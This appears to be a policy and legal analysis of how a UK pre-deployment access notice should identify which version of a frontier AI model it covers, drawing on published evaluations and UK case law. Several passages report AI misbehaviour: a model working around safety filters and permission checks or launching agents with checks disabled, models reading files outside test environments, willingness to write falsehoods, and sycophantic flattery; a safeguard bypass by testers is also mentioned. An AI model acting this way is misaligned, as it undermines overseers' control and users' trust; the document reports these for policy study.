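# Specifying which model version a UK pre-deployment access notice covers

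## How frontier models change, and how the UK tests them today

A pre-deployment access notice would legally require an AI developer to let government officials test a model before its release. UK law has no such notice. Since November 2023, the government has had a body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. This body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests only what developers agree to show it. In late 2026, a parliamentary committee and the head of the Secret Intelligence Service both argued for firmer arrangements than this.

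A developer trains a frontier model for months, saving many versions along the way, then trains it further to behave like an assistant, adds filters, releases it, and keeps changing it. An access notice for "Model X" could refer to the model at any of these stages, so a developer could comply with its wording while handing over something quite different from what the public later gets.

### From the first training run to release

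On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one set of weights. The *System Card* (2026), published with the release, describes how Anthropic made and tested them and reports the test results.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. They start close to random. In the initial run, which developers call pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in a vast collection. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. Anthropic used material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models had generated. To guess well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and programming. It also has to learn some virology and network security,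 which is why governments take an interest.

Pretraining uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips fail. Developers therefore save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that a crash loses only hours of work and partly to check the model's progress. Anthropic calls them snapshots. In section 1.4 of the card, it explains that it takes snapshots at various points in training, that different versions of the model exist during that time, and that its published results come from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Anyone with a checkpoint file and the right software can run the model, test it or train it further, whatever the developer does later. An outsider can't tell how much two versions differ just from knowing that they are separate checkpoints. Consecutive checkpoints late in a run may be practically indistinguishable, but checkpoints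 with a burst of specialised training between them may differ noticeably.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers first show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Anthropic says it aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's constitution, its statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Post-training also improves a model's skills. Practice at long programming jobs, or at operating a computer, makes a model better at those jobs, and the training that Anthropic reviewed for this model included computer-use environments. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining can therefore be much less capable than the finished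 model.

Post-training is also where the versions start to branch. A developer can train several models from one checkpoint, often including a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training and no filters or monitoring meant to stop harmful use. Testers want this version because refusals hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic used the helpful-only variant to test whether its new model could run an online influence campaign, and the variant scored in the range that the company associates with the second tier of its harmful-manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to tell strong models apart and because the people being influenced were simulated. Testing the ordinary version might still have been less informative, since a low score could have reflected only refusals.

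Some safeguards are in a model's weights and others are outside them, and loose wording hides the difference. Refusal training changes the weights. Filters are usually separate programs that read a conversation and block parts of it, so a developer can add or remove them without touching the weights. In the summary of its card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but in section 1.4 it describes the same model as having no safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, presumably because the refusals are in the weights. If a notice asked Anthropic for "the version without safeguards", the company could in good faith send either Mythos 5.1 or the helpful-only variant, and officials would learn different things from each.

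A model's configuration is everything the developer sets around the weights when the model runs: the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything, the tools it can use, the filters, and the amount of computing allowed for a task. Changing the configuration alone can change test results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer website, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and over longer conversations. Configuration can also make a model more capable. With a code editor, internet access and several hours, the same weights can finish work that they could not finish in one reply.

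The release candidate is the checkpoint and configuration that a developer intends to release unless testing finds a problem. Outside testers may not receive it. Anthropic has external evaluators test different iterations of a model, with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and uses their findings when deciding whether to launch. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it means that "tested before release" can refer to different versions of a model, and someone reading the phrase in a press notice cannot tell which.

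The new model's knowledge stops at June 2026 and Anthropic released it on 1 September, which left three months or less for any training and testing after the last of that data. Staff were already using the model before the release. Anthropic monitored this internal use and found that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks switched off.

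A model can also change after release. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said it planned to relax the model's cyber safeguards for vetted organisations "in the near future" and was still working to make its filters harder to defeat and less prone to block harmless requests. Either change would alter what users can get from the system without changing its weights. Developers also retrain models to produce new weights, sometimes without changing the version number. The step from 5 to 5.1 looks small, but an outsider cannot tell from the number whether the developer trained the old model a little further or started again with a new initial run. That distinction determines whether the two versions belong to the same model family, meaning all the versions descended from one large initial run. A family can be broad, and only the developer can tell which versions belong to it.

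### Testing by agreement

AISI enters this process at whatever point a developer invites it in. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the official description of its role in a written answer of April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). He said the institute works closely with AI companies to assess safeguards and suggest mitigations, had tested over 30 models, and exists to build an evidence base for government decisions. He added that the government wants the vast majority of AI systems regulated at the point of use, which in practice means by whichever regulator already covers the hospital, bank or school using them. That policy leaves little room for a general power over models before anyone uses them.

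In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations under the voluntary arrangement, and count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. They also note that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on developers' goodwill. A developer that cooperates freely may lend engineers, explain odd results, and provide a helpful-only version that it would contest if ordered to hand it over, but it can also stop cooperating without giving a reason.

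The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Its reporters called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after release. They also reported that comparable American organisations did get access to the model. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the preview version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

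Anthropic has given no public reason. According to the newspaper, British officials fear that American AI companies are turning protectionist. TNW had not verified the story independently. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to it without criticising Anthropic, saying that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners "including Anthropic" and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The withheld model may therefore be an exception. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

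The same report gives reason to doubt that a statute would settle the matter. In June 2026 the US government put temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and cut off foreign users. A British notice served on Anthropic that month would probably have asked the company for access that its own government had just forbidden.

### The committee's case and the government's

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a cross-party report by Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and recommends that the government act on each. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee writes that AISI is not a regulator, and that as long as developers cooperate by choice, nobody can be sure they will share a new model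 before launch, report an incident, or act when the government's view of a model's safety differs from their own.

An access notice would address only the first of those complaints. The committee treats the others as separate gaps, each with its own heading: incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on internal deployment, and a power to halt deployment. A drafter should keep them separate too. An order to let officials test a model is less restrictive than an order to stop releasing it, and much of the argument against mandatory testing is really an argument against orders to stop a release.

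Blaise Metreweli, chief of the Secret Intelligence Service, called at the Doha Forum on 5 December for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted such evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and she included open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. She also contrasted annual worldwide spending on AI, more than £2 trillion, with the £80 million a year that AISI receives. A notice covering every checkpoint of every model would overwhelm an institute of that size.

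Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected mandatory testing on the BBC the next day. He gave two main reasons. A British law would have limited effect on frontier development, which is concentrated in the United States and China. Overseas developers may also withhold their products from a country that regulates alone, leaving it without the systems it needs to defend itself against attackers who use AI. Business Quarter adds that British organisations mostly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services from abroad, so a requirement that delayed a release could affect many industries at once.

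The committee and the minister both recognise that the UK depends on foreign developers. The committee writes that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. But Reynolds thinks this dependence makes compulsion risky, while the committee sees the risk in relying on the developers' cooperation. The Mythos 5.1 episode gives the committee's view some support because, if the report is right, the UK lost early access to a major model without having passed any law that might have provoked the developer. It does not refute Reynolds, however, because missing one test is a smaller loss than missing out on a product, and nobody knows how a developer would respond to an actual order.

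The burden a notice imposes should influence that response. The minister reportedly objected to legislation that restrains the pace of development. A notice that asks for two weeks' access to one identified release candidate restrains it very little, but one that covered "the model and all related versions", with new tests after each update, would come close to what he described. Specifying versions precisely therefore has some political as well as technical value.

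The government prefers to act through the G20 group of large economies, which the UK chairs in 2027 and where it proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, but it has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before international talks conclude. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to a Commons committee: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the third principle would have independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", check whether developers manage risks effectively. Officials working from outside would have to name a checkpoint in a written notice, whereas embedded experts could see checkpoints as they appear and would have less need to name one in advance.

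### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Readers may mistake a bill already in Parliament for the missing power. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates the UK's rules on the security of essential networks, and on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to it on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government better understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow.

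Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more widely, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to test their platforms. If that reading is right, officials might one day use the clause to examine a model before its release. This power would still differ from an access notice, because its stated purpose concerns incidents, which come to light after something has gone wrong, and neither account describes a duty on developers to submit a model before release. Much of the detail, including the definitions of which companies and systems the power covers, is left to later regulations, so developers cannot determine from the clause which checkpoint to hand over.

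The actions of the committee and Reynolds also suggest that the clause neither provides statutory access to models nor makes testing mandatory. When the committee opened its inquiry in October, it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the Bill's new protections against the evidence it heard, including on how companies run their safety tests. A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee still listed statutory access to models as a gap. Reynolds probably would not have argued against mandatory testing in December if he thought his own government had just legislated for it.

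The government proposed the clause as an amendment to a Bill that had not yet become law. According to the UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons in November 2025, MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, and the Lords held committee sittings on it on 1 and 3 September. Peers have to agree to the amendment, and because the Commons had already passed the Bill, MPs have to accept the addition too before the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act. A drafter who wants to refer to the clause should first check its current wording and the Bill's current stage, and should not cite it as law in force without confirming Royal Assent.

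### What the drafter has to decide

There is no existing power to borrow from, so a notice would have to answer three questions itself. The first is whether it covers a single checkpoint, a checkpoint in a stated configuration, or a whole model family, and how each side could later prove that officials tested the version the developer released. The second is how to treat stronger versions. A developer may hold a helpful-only variant, or a more capable model that only its own staff use, and testing only the release candidate could lead officials to underestimate what the company has built. The third is which later changes are material, meaning large enough under the notice's own test to require fresh access. Filters may change from week to week, and the developer may release new weights under an old name.

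## How much a tested version can differ from the released one

Published tests include several cases where versions of a model differed enough to change what officials would have concluded, so it matters how precisely a notice identifies the version it covers. Some of these cases rest on very few trials, and some involve abilities that no government would test for. The cases also differ in whether the weights, the safeguards or the configuration changed. This difference matters because a notice that specifies only the weights does not cover a filter that the developer replaces the night before launch.

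### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company offered it only to partner organisations in a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

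According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and completed the attack in three of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial machinery. Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This limits how well the scores predict real attacks, but it matters less when comparing two checkpoints on the same network.

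AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI added that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates even without a new release.

The Glasswing partners appear to have had the stronger checkpoint from the start. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, and a much stronger "April" version that Glasswing partners could use from 7 April. It attributes AISI's newer results to the April version. If that is right, AISI's first published evaluation described a weaker model than the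 one partners already had. Anthropic's system card is consistent with this but does not confirm it. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and took most of the card's results from the final snapshot. The card lists government organisations among the outside testers but does not state which snapshot they received.

Ten attempts per network is a small sample, so it is harder to say how much stronger the later checkpoint was. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two checkpoints were equally good. For 3 successes out of ten against 6 out of ten, the two-sided value is about 0.37, so chance alone could easily explain the gap. On "Cooling Tower", the later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of ten attempts, and Epoch AI puts every other model, including the earlier checkpoint, at 0 of ten. Comparing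 the two checkpoints there gives a value of about 0.21. An exact test that combines the two networks, while comparing attempts only within each network, gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Epoch AI's index draws on more data, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. The April version scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These intervals overlap, and different organisations ran different benchmarks on the two versions. The index also includes AISI's own simulated networks, so it is not a fully independent check. The later version was probably better at cyber attacks, but nobody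 has measured the difference well. An official who had seen only the early version would have reported that the model could not finish "Cooling Tower", which was wrong for the partners' version.

### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the general public two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Public access to a model with comparable hacking skills made safeguards much more important. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a monitor outside the weights. A fast classifier flags conversations about cyber security, and a second model checks those and blocks risky answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive uses for vetted customers.

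OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, for capability testing, AISI received "a representative launch checkpoint" and another checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests. It says the model finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 of 10. Neither organisation attributed the difference to a new checkpoint, which is another reason to distrust small changes in these counts.

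AISI also tested the safeguards, and its experts took six hours to find a single method that got past them on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked because, OpenAI writes, there was "a configuration issue in the version provided". The public therefore got safeguards that AISI had not confirmed were effective, although the model's weights may have been the same as those it tested.

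OpenAI has other evidence that the updates worked. It commissioned outside red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) from those campaigns. This evidence covers only the attacks that those campaigns found, and OpenAI does not state there whether AISI's method was among them. The configuration could still be vulnerable to new attacks, which a fresh search by AISI would have tested for.

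Shakeel Hashim argued in the newsletter Transformer (*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026) that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. He accepted that the new safeguards might hold and that account monitoring adds some protection. His point is sound for the safeguards, but it does not undermine AISI's capability results, because those depend on the weights, which a change of filter does not alter. A notice that named only the checkpoint would wrongly treat the safeguards test as complete, while one that treated any change of filter as a new model would discard valid capability results.

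OpenAI says it gave both AISI and the American government's testing centre a "representative launch checkpoint", and it describes the version that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examined as a representative checkpoint of the final model. The word "representative" also deserves a drafter's attention because it implies that OpenAI itself judged the checkpoint close enough to the released one, though that judgement may well have been correct.

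### One model under different test software

Developers call the software between a model and any test a harness. It passes the task to the model, returns the model's actions, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The harness is part of the configuration, and changing it can affect a score more than months of training.

The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games built by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of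 62.7 per cent for the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent for the Provider Adapter. The two scores used different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting, so it is fairer to compare the results within each row below.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
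| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at the max reasoning setting and by 80 points at the low setting. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at any setting in the Standard harness. The run at max also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

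OpenAI had noticed the effect a few weeks earlier in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both behaviours raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own measurements on Astra support the same conclusion.

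ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the plain harness, because it treats every company's model alike. But an official deciding whether a model is dangerous should care more about what a capable user could get out of it, and testing with a worse harness than customers have makes the model look safer than it is. The gap between harnesses was measured on puzzle games, though, and may be much smaller on tests of cyber attacks or biology. AISI reports a milder version of the same problem in its own work. To keep results comparable over time, it limits some cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses simple software, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do.

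Products with the same name can also differ. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, warns that OpenAI's test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces, because the instructions and tools are different. It adds in a footnote that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode is slightly different from the GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI offers to programmers.

Configuration can even determine which model answers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights, but when Fable's filters flag a cyber security request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the filters fired across all its cyber capability tests, and concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. In one outside test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in code, Opus 4.8 produced 95 per cent of the valid responses to requests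 sent to Fable 5.1. Officials who asked for "the publicly released model" to run a cyber test would therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Results changed slightly on some measures and considerably on others between Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1, with some rising and others falling. Anthropic ran the following tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

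| Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, out of 250 trials | 221 | 245 |
| Top scores on the OSS-Fuzz test | 13 | 17 |
| OSS-Fuzz trials with any success | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.09% | 94.67% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.03% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was better at building attacks but no better at finding flaws. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes from an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working attack, without facing all of the browser's normal defences. The rise from 221 to 245 out of 250 trials is very unlikely to be chance. Fisher's test would give a p-value below 0.0001 if the trials were independent, but they are five trials on each of 50 kinds of crash, which weakens the evidence somewhat. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source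 software and has to find a flaw and exploit it. Four more top scores could easily be luck, and the share of trials with any success fell slightly.

It was also somewhat less safe in conversation. When Anthropic gave both models harmful requests in seven languages, the share of failed answers rose from about 2.9 to 5.3 per cent. In longer conversations, 5.1 did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to write things it knew were false when instructed to and the harm seemed low. But it tried to reach outside its test environment much less often than Mythos 5, and its overall score for misaligned behaviour improved.

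These differences are mostly modest, and configuration can outweigh them. On the consumer website, with Anthropic's standing instructions, the same weights gave harmless responses 99.53 per cent of the time. Adding the instructions raised the score by nearly five points, about twice the change from 5 to 5.1.

Some faults persist from one version to the next. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that final and near-final snapshots of Fable 5.1 read files outside their test environment, and later found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Results from an earlier version can therefore be useful when a developer withholds the new one, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. But officials could not have learned from AISI's work on older Claude models that Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting Firefox and worse at declining harmful requests.

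### Three cases from 2024 and 2025

Tested and released versions were already publicly known to differ before governments tested models as closely as they do now. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 reasoning model. ARC Prize tested it on an earlier set of puzzles, where it scored 75.7 per cent at the lower of two computing settings and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured a lower score of 53 per cent at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that all its computing settings were smaller than those in the preview, so both the weights and the configuration had changed.

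The same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released for download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. The two versions differed in their post-training, so a notice that identified Maverick by its initial training run would have covered both and would not have identified which one officials had.

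OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, later in April 2025, was a different sort of failure, because the company had tested the version it released. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI changed its post-training, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and kept the name. Within days users were sharing examples of the model flattering them and praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery. Access to the right weights would have helped officials only if they had thought to look for it.

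### How often versions differ

No one has published how often the tested version differs from the released one. AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, and the public record shows important changes between the version AISI tested and the version users received in two cases, the weights of Mythos Preview and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. Two is a minimum, since AISI does not routinely publish which checkpoint it tested and developers have little reason to disclose that the released one was different.

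The cases here are also a selected sample, because people are more likely to write about a model that drops from second place to 32nd than about a checkpoint that behaved exactly like its successor. The published gaps are therefore probably larger than is typical. They could also understate how often gaps occur, because mismatches that no outsider detects don't get reported.

Smaller changes seem to be routine. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. The company evidently expects a model to keep changing after release under the same name. Differences in configuration are probably even more common, since a developer that sells one model through a chat product, a programming tool and a direct connection for businesses has several configurations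 in use from the first day.

A notice needs to focus mainly on changes that a version number does not reveal. New weights under an old name are the most serious, because they can alter any ability at once, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-4o changed in this way. Revisions to safeguards that officials have already tested are the next most serious, at least for a model that is safe to sell only because of its safeguards. Officials also need a harness and a computing budget at least as good as a paying customer's, and they need to know when a filter is sending their questions to another model. An announced change such as 5 to 5.1 is easier to catch, but the Firefox and harmful-request results are reason not to assume that earlier test results still apply.

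## Choosing what the notice describes: one version, a configured system or a model family

UK regulators already send companies legally binding demands for information, under Acts that let the regulator describe what it wants without naming it exactly. But courts and tribunals have rejected official notices whose recipients could not tell what to do. The drafter of an access notice can therefore describe the model in several ways, as long as the developer can tell from the description which version to hand over.

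### How existing Acts let regulators describe what they want

Section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the two main financial regulators demand from a firm either particular information or documents, or any of a kind that the notice describes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a similar choice when it uses its power under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, because section 102 requires its notice to "specify or describe" the information. Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has the loosest wording, and lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demand anything within a category that its notice describes.

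The three formulas probably differ little in practice. A demand for "all safety test reports on Model X" would satisfy any of them, and none requires the regulator to identify individual documents. That suits an access notice, because officials rarely know what a developer calls its files. Ofcom must also explain why it requires the information, and that rule would be useful to copy. If officials write that they want to learn whether the public version's safeguards withstand attack, the developer can tell that a helpful-only version will not meet their need.

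All three powers concern information, and officials need more than information to test a model. A court might accept a file of weights as information, but testers also need chips, software and tools. Ofcom can require a company to let an authorised person watch a test remotely, with at least seven days' notice, and the CMA can require a company to perform a test that the notice specifies. In both cases the company runs the test. An Act that let AISI run its own tests would have to provide expressly for access to a model and define "model".

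### Notices too vague to obey

The best-known authority on vague notices is the Court of Appeal's *Miller-Mead v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1962, reported 1963), which concerned a caravan site in Warwickshire. The site had lawfully held caravans for storage, repair and sale since 1942. From 1955 people also lived in caravans there, and the court held that a temporary permission had allowed this until December 1956. By 1961 there were ten inhabited caravans. The planning authority ordered the owner to remove "the caravans" and to stop parking caravans on the site. Lord Justice Upjohn called the inhabited caravans "live" and the stored ones "dead". The order covered both, although the authority had no right to order the removal of the dead ones.

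The court upheld the notice, which the Minister had by then limited to live caravans. Upjohn asked whether such a notice tells the recipient fairly "what he has done wrong and what he must do to remedy it". He also distinguished three defects. If the recipient cannot tell with reasonable certainty what steps to take, the notice is "so much waste paper" and the recipient need not comply. A notice that is clear but based on false facts stands until someone with the power to quash it does so. A notice that is clear but requires too much can still take effect in a reduced form. An access notice for "Mythos 5.1 and every version derived from it" would probably be clear but excessive, while one for "the relevant version of Mythos 5.1" might be too unclear to require compliance.

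The Minister could reduce the notice only because planning law let him correct immaterial errors and vary a notice in the appellant's favour. An access notice Act should include a similar power, since without one a judge might have to strike down an excessive notice entirely. But this power would not help officials who asked for too little. If they asked for Fable 5.1 when they needed Mythos 5.1, they would have to serve a new notice.

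Upjohn also discussed an earlier House of Lords case, East Riding County Council v Park Estate (Bridlington) Ltd. The authority had deliberately used the words "planning control" to cover any breach of any planning Act, and Lord Simonds considered this an illegitimate way to frame a notice that carried penalties. The authority's lawyers argued that general words did no harm, because the owner knew the facts better than the authority did. Lord Morton rejected this because the statute required the authority to specify those facts. Officials might be tempted to make the same argument about a developer, which knows its own checkpoints far better than AISI does, but they would probably lose if the new Act required them to specify the checkpoint.

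Upjohn's test only partly carries over from planning. The part about what the recipient has done wrong is irrelevant, because an access notice, unlike an enforcement notice, doesn't allege a breach of the law. The part about what the recipient must do fits better. Upjohn insisted on clarity because penalties could follow, and he compared the enforcement notice to an injunction. An access notice would need penalties behind it too. A judge would still start from the wording of the new Act, as Upjohn started from the planning Act.

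Courts have reasoned similarly outside planning. In *BT Fleet Ltd v McKenna* (2005), the High Court considered a safety notice that ordered a company to avoid the need for staff to handle loads manually. The inspector would have considered an alternative, such as training, but the notice did not mention one. According to Building, a construction magazine, the Health and Safety Executive argued that the defects did not invalidate the notice because the law did not oblige the inspector to give directions about the remedy. The judge still found the notice inadequate because the company could not tell from it what was wrong, why, and what the inspector expected. He also held that the magistrates were wrong to try to improve the notice by adding to it. If officials would accept either of two versions of a model, the notice should therefore mention both.

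Tax cases are a closer match, because a tax information notice can be issued without accusing anyone either. In *Couldwell Concrete Flooring Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (First-tier Tribunal, 2015), the tax authority, HMRC, had asked a company for "the miles travelled and the total amounts paid to the individuals" over a little more than three years. The tribunal could not tell whether HMRC meant business or private miles, or which vehicles, payments and individuals it had in mind. HMRC's representative agreed that the request was ambiguous but offered no better wording. The tribunal found the request too vague even to vary and set it aside.

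The tribunal's reasoning would apply to almost any access notice. HMRC may demand only what it reasonably requires to check a company's tax, and the tribunal said it could not be satisfied that a vague and ambiguous request met this test. A new Act would almost certainly contain a similar limit, as the Online Safety Act does by requiring Ofcom to act proportionately. A developer could use that limit to attack vague wording even if the Act had no separate rule about clarity. In RD Utilities v HMRC (2014), the tribunal set aside another request because neither side could have known whether the company had complied, according to *badly drafted sch 36 notice set aside* on the tax website Ross Martin. First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals. Both requests were also unusually bad, so they show what fails but give little idea of how much detail is enough.

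The cases also leave some doubt about whether earlier correspondence can clarify an unclear notice. Upjohn refused to look beyond the "four corners" of the document, and said that an injunction covers earlier papers only if it expressly incorporates them. The tribunal in Couldwell considered the background to the tax enquiry but still found the request unclear. AISI and a developer may have discussed "the new model" by email for months before a notice arrives. A careful drafter would attach the important messages, in case a judge follows Upjohn.

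### Describing a model that does not exist yet

A notice that arrives early enough to be useful will often concern a model that the developer has not finished. Existing information powers only partly deal with this. Ofcom and the CMA can both require a company to "obtain or generate" information. Ofcom can require it at stated intervals, so some of what it receives may not have existed when it sent the notice. The CMA can require a company to keep information that it would otherwise have thrown away, which could include old checkpoints.

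These words still fit test results better than they fit a model. A developer could reasonably reply that a report on its model is information it can generate, but next year's model is a product it might not build. HMRC's power has no equivalent wording, and in the Couldwell case HMRC's representative accepted that HMRC could not make the company convert sales records into an electronic format. The tribunal did not decide whether requests for information, rather than documents, might be different.

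Parliament has used express words when it wanted investigators to reach future material. Under the *Terrorism Act 2000*, a judge can make an order about material that is "expected to come into existence" within 28 days. The *National Security Act 2023* has a similar power for confidential material that is likely to come into existence in that time. Under much the same procedure in both Acts, the recipient must notify a named officer as soon as reasonably practicable after obtaining the material, and then normally has seven days to produce it or give access. A court could well conclude that an Act without such express words does not cover things that do not yet exist.

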